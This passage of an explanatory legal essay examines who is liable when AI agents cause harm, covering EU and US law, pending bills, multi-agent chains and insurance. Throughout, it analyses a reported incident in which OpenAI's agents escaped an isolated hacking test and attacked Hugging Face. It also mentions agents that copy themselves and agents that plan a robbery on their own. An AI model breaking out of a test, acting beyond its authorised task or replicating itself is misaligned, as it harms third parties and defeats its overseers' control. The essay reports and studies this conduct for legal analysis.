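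The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. A victim must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove fault. If a developer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

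A developer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, though states can restrict this defence. Matthias's manufacturer could try to use it, but the defence is hard to establish because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not just on what the manufacturer knew.

The directive would help neither the woman nor Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. In Europe she would have to rely on data protection law or on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because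 it saw no prospect of agreement.

Victims normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their own state has enacted it, so if their state misses the December deadline, they have to use the old law.

### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for an employee's wrong if the employee committed it in the course of his work. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the goal it had set for them, a high score on a test, so OpenAI would probably have been liable if the law treated agents like employees.

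It might not have been liable if the agents had been pursuing a goal of their own picked up accidentally in training, because they would then have resembled the bouncer who left his post. Extending vicarious liability to agents would thus protect victims least from the agents that departed furthest from their developers' intentions.

Leaving the law as it is creates a different problem. The firm whose well-tested agent cut its false reports from forty a month to twenty still harms twenty people a month, but it is liable to none of them. Before it used the agent, it was liable to the thirty-five people a month whom its clerks had carelessly reported, if the law recognises this kind of loss.

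Some lawyers think companies are already responsible for their agents. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that an influential American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company cannot claim that its agent acted independently. This reasoning works well for promises and statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistake about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

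But owning a tool does not make someone liable for every accident with it. A driver whose brakes fail despite proper servicing is not negligent. The tribunal in *Moffatt* also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Treating an agent as a tool rules out the excuse that the agent itself is responsible, but a negligence claim still requires carelessness, so Weil's worry remains.

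Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at companies that used them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it was an agent of those employers, according to an article on Mondaq. "Agent" has its older legal meaning here and refers to Workday, to which the employers had delegated part of their hiring, not to its software. The ruling is important for AI supply chains because it suggests that a supplier can be directly liable to people with whom it has no contract. Part of the case concerns discriminatory effects, which Mobley can prove without showing that anyone intended them. However, the ruling rests on employment law and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, so it offers little help to a woman with a false debt.

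### Strict liability and the law of animals

Some activities remain dangerous even when people carry them out carefully. If blasting, crop dusting or keeping a wild animal causes the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, courts hold the person doing it liable, however careful they were. Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows why. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had isolated the test, but neither measure prevented the attack.

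Under strict liability, the collection firm would have to compensate the five people whom it could not protect at a reasonable cost. It still wouldn't spend $50,000 to avoid $10,000 of claims, so the number of errors per match would stay the same. But it would have to count those claims as a cost of using the agent, and would stop using it if the total cost exceeded the benefit.

Courts may hesitate to go as far as Weil wants. They traditionally reserve this kind of liability for uncommon activities that carry a serious risk of physical harm. That may include training a model that can attack power stations, but it does not include matching names to debts. The Future of Life Institute wants legislators to decide instead. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill drafted for the group, would impose strict liability on frontier developers, but only for catastrophic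 harm.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would cover smaller harms. As Weil describes them, the developer would pay if an AI system did something that would have been a legal wrong had a human done it, and neither the user nor anyone who adapted the model intended it or was careless. These conditions are close to Himmelreich's conditions for a responsibility gap. The woman wrongly reported by the firm that took every reasonable precaution would therefore have a claim against the developer, although nobody was to blame.

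In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody is accountable for them, as medieval English law did with dogs, foxes and wolves.

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot | "Fox", such as a free model that thousands of people have modified |
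| High risk | "Pit bull", such as software that ranks emergency patients | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and make copies of themselves |

Under the article's scheme, owners would pay for harm done by AI agents classed as Pomeranians and would face closer regulation for pit bulls. Society would mostly tolerate foxes and keep wolves away from anything dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were escaped pit bulls, though the article presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI had the money to pay for the damage. This diagnosis is more hopeful because an owner can be made to contain its agents better.

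The two animal comparisons also imply different rules about knowledge. Under the traditional common law, a tiger's keeper is strictly liable even for its first attack, whereas a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. If the rule for dogs applied to AI agents, the first developer whose agents broke into another company might have escaped strict liability, but later ones would not. The choice between the rules therefore matters most for new kinds of failure.

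### Crimes that require intent

The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits people from "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, so both a prosecution and a civil suit would be difficult.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* shows how the requirement of intent could leave no one liable for crimes outside computers too. An AI agent can already hire people through online labour platforms. If a user plans a robbery and has her agent hire a courier who knows nothing about it, the user is guilty and the courier is not. But if she gives the agent a lawful task and it plans the robbery itself, perhaps no human has a guilty mind. The paper proposes strict liability for users and hired workers who ignore commonly known risks,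 and for developers who cause widespread harm. This seems particularly harsh on hired workers, who are likely to know the least about the plan and have the least power to change it.

The law professor Daniel Gervais and the Stanford fellow John Nay argue that missing intent need not prevent liability. Courts cannot see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. According to the commentary on Mondaq, Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent, without making the agent a legal person. Courts would consider how far the agent went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether it was designed to win people's trust, how hard it is to explain and where it was deployed.

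The comparison with companies supports only part of this. When a court attributes intent to a company, it normally starts with employees who had that intent. In the Hugging Face case there seem to be none, so the court would have to take the new step of attributing a machine's apparent intent to the company. One of the five considerations also counts against the proposal. The further an agent departs from its instructions, the more it seems to act intentionally, but the weaker the reason for treating its intention as the company's. Legislators could still decide that companies should be liable in such cases. That would in effect be strict liability, which is much easier to defend for compensation than for prison.

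The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would rewrite the computer-crime rules. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it, so courts would have to decide what recklessness means for software. The rule for developers is clearer, as they would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

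### What Congress might change

Congress had passed no statute on liability for AI agents by November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright, and the proposals before it differ on who should pay. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would allow product liability claims against developers and would let a deployer be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make the developer and the deployer both liable for the whole harm if both contributed to it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

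Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This could matter to the woman in the debt case, who was never a customer of any of the companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their products, if the developers publish key design details, according to PYMNTS. Lummis's approach makes sense if doctors can judge the system's advice from those details, but they often can't.

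Federal law might also weaken state law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an earlier draft, which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years but leave general laws in place. Ordinary negligence law would therefore still apply under the earlier draft, but a state law that imposed strict liability for internal tests might be blocked.

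None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass expire in early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any legislation as uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act sooner.

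### Three companies in a chain

Most of these rules assume that the victim knows which agent harmed her. Suppose companies X, Y and Z each build and run their own agent. X's agent manages rent accounts. It finds Y's agent in an online directory and asks it to match tenants in arrears to people with credit records. Y's agent scores each match from 1 to 5, where 5 means very doubtful, and calls Z's agent to report the debts. In most systems that Z's agent works with, 5 means almost certain, so it reads the score that way and reports a woman who owes nothing. Each agent worked as its maker intended, and no human chose to combine them.

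Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current law poorly suits such chains. AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies is responsible. Its wording probably stops each company from blaming its own agent's autonomy, but each can still blame the other two.

Under product liability law, the maker of a component is normally liable only if the component itself is defective or if the maker helped to fit it into the finished product. Otherwise the assembler is responsible. Y and Z can each say that nothing was wrong with their scoring systems. Srinivasan asks whether X counts as an assembler, since it never specified the other agents and its own agent connected to them while running.

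A court could reasonably decide that it does. Although X did not choose Y, it designed an agent that hands work to unfamiliar agents without checking that they use the same scale. A safer design would be simple, since the agents could exchange definitions before exchanging scores. The argument against X is weaker if Y's agent concealed from X's agent that it would call Z's.

Once companies are found liable, the rules on joint liability determine how much of the loss the woman can recover from each. Suppose she loses $30,000 and a court finds X 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%, but Z has no money. If each company owes only its own share, she cannot recover Z's $6,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect everything from X, which can then try to recover some of it from Y. In the table, X and Y split Z's share in proportion to their own.

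| Rule | She receives | X pays in the end | Y pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays its own share | $24,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $30,000 | $18,750 | $11,250 |

Neither rule establishes that a company is liable, so the woman receives nothing under either if she can't show that any of the companies was careless or sold something defective.

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not identify the culprit. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a man in the eye. The court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, which nobody has shown of X, Y and Z. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is closer to the woman's case. A patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder, and the same court expected all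 the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct, because he had been unconscious and couldn't know what they had done. The woman doesn't know what the agents did either. However, the medical team had worked together on one patient, whereas Y may never have heard of X, so a court might refuse to extend the rule to the agents' case.

Good records would make this less important. Srinivasan would require a log of every handover, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. In this case the logs would show that Y's agent sent a score of 5 without a definition and that Z's agent took it to mean near certainty. A court could then ask which company should have defined the scale or checked it. Without the logs, each company could plausibly say that the error began elsewhere.

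The woman could not learn whom to sue from a log that identifies an agent only by a temporary account number. Srinivasan therefore wants a verifiable link from each agent to its developer, and Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. A draft of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have required providers to link each agent to its human operator, according to CyberScoop. Warner introduced the bill later, on the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A victim may need the names of both the developer and the operator, since each can be at fault.

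Logs can record what passed between the agents, but they may not show why a model acted as it did or what its developer's staff knew about the risk. A court needs emails, test results and witnesses to establish those facts.

Srinivasan mentions several ways to divide liability, including a presumption that the company whose agent coordinated the work is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. This option looks best for the woman, because she would have one obvious company to sue. X would also have a strong reason to keep logs and deal only with agents it could identify, since it would need that evidence to recover money from Y and Z. The presumption would work badly if X were a tiny firm with no assets, because larger companies could have such firms do the coordinating.

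### When winning a case is not enough

Contracts can undo much of what liability law achieves. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers of AI agents now tells business customers in its terms that they are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The woman never agreed to those terms, so they don't stop her from suing the developer. But if the collection firm has promised to reimburse the developer, the firm bears the loss, and the developer has what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. Under Blackburn's draft, terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The EU's directive already bars companies from excluding their liability to victims, though it largely leaves them free to shift the cost among themselves.

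A defendant that cannot pay also has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 million, so its expected liability is only $10,000. It would refuse to spend $20,000 on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent fifty times that amount in expected harm.

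Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, starting when a developer first uses a model internally or even earlier. An insurer that has to pay the full $1 billion will charge the developer about $1 million or insist on the safeguard. But insurers rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year. If thousands of firms use one model, a single flaw could harm all their customers at once, and no insurer could cover the total.

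For risks too large to insure, Weil would have courts add punitive damages in cases where less harm occurred. If a test caused $1 million of damage but also had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the developer would pay compensation plus about $10 million, the expected loss from the disaster. This would give developers a reason to care about disasters that would bankrupt them, but courts would have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so they would still have to find a culprit. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

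The congressional panel that Keith describes also discussed another model, the Price-Anderson Act. It requires operators of American nuclear plants to buy private insurance and to share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a limit. A similar pool of AI developers could pay more than any one of them, and each would have a reason to watch the others. Victims of a disaster whose costs exceeded the limit would still depend on the government.

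Liability can also discourage companies from admitting what happened. Weil notes that Hugging Face would face few practical obstacles in court because OpenAI had identified itself and described its decision to weaken the safeguards. Under negligence, a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to hide evidence of carelessness. Strict liability removes that reason, because the developer owes the same amount however careful it was, but it gives a careful developer more reason to hide that its agents were involved.

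A victim may receive full compensation even though nobody has repaired the agent. Some claimants therefore ask for court orders as well as, or instead of, money. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and wants a court to stop it from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. An order like this could prevent harm, rather than compensate for it afterwards. But a judge who knows much less about the models than OpenAI does would have to decide which safeguards are good enough and whether the company had complied.

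The US Fair Credit Reporting Act ties liability to correction more directly. The woman cannot sue the collection firm merely because its first report was false. She has to dispute the report through the credit bureau, and the firm becomes liable to her if it then fails to investigate properly, normally within 30 days. This gives the firm a reason to correct her record quickly without anyone having to decide who was to blame for the original error. But it works only if she notices the report, and the firm can withdraw it without changing the agent, which will go on reporting other people.
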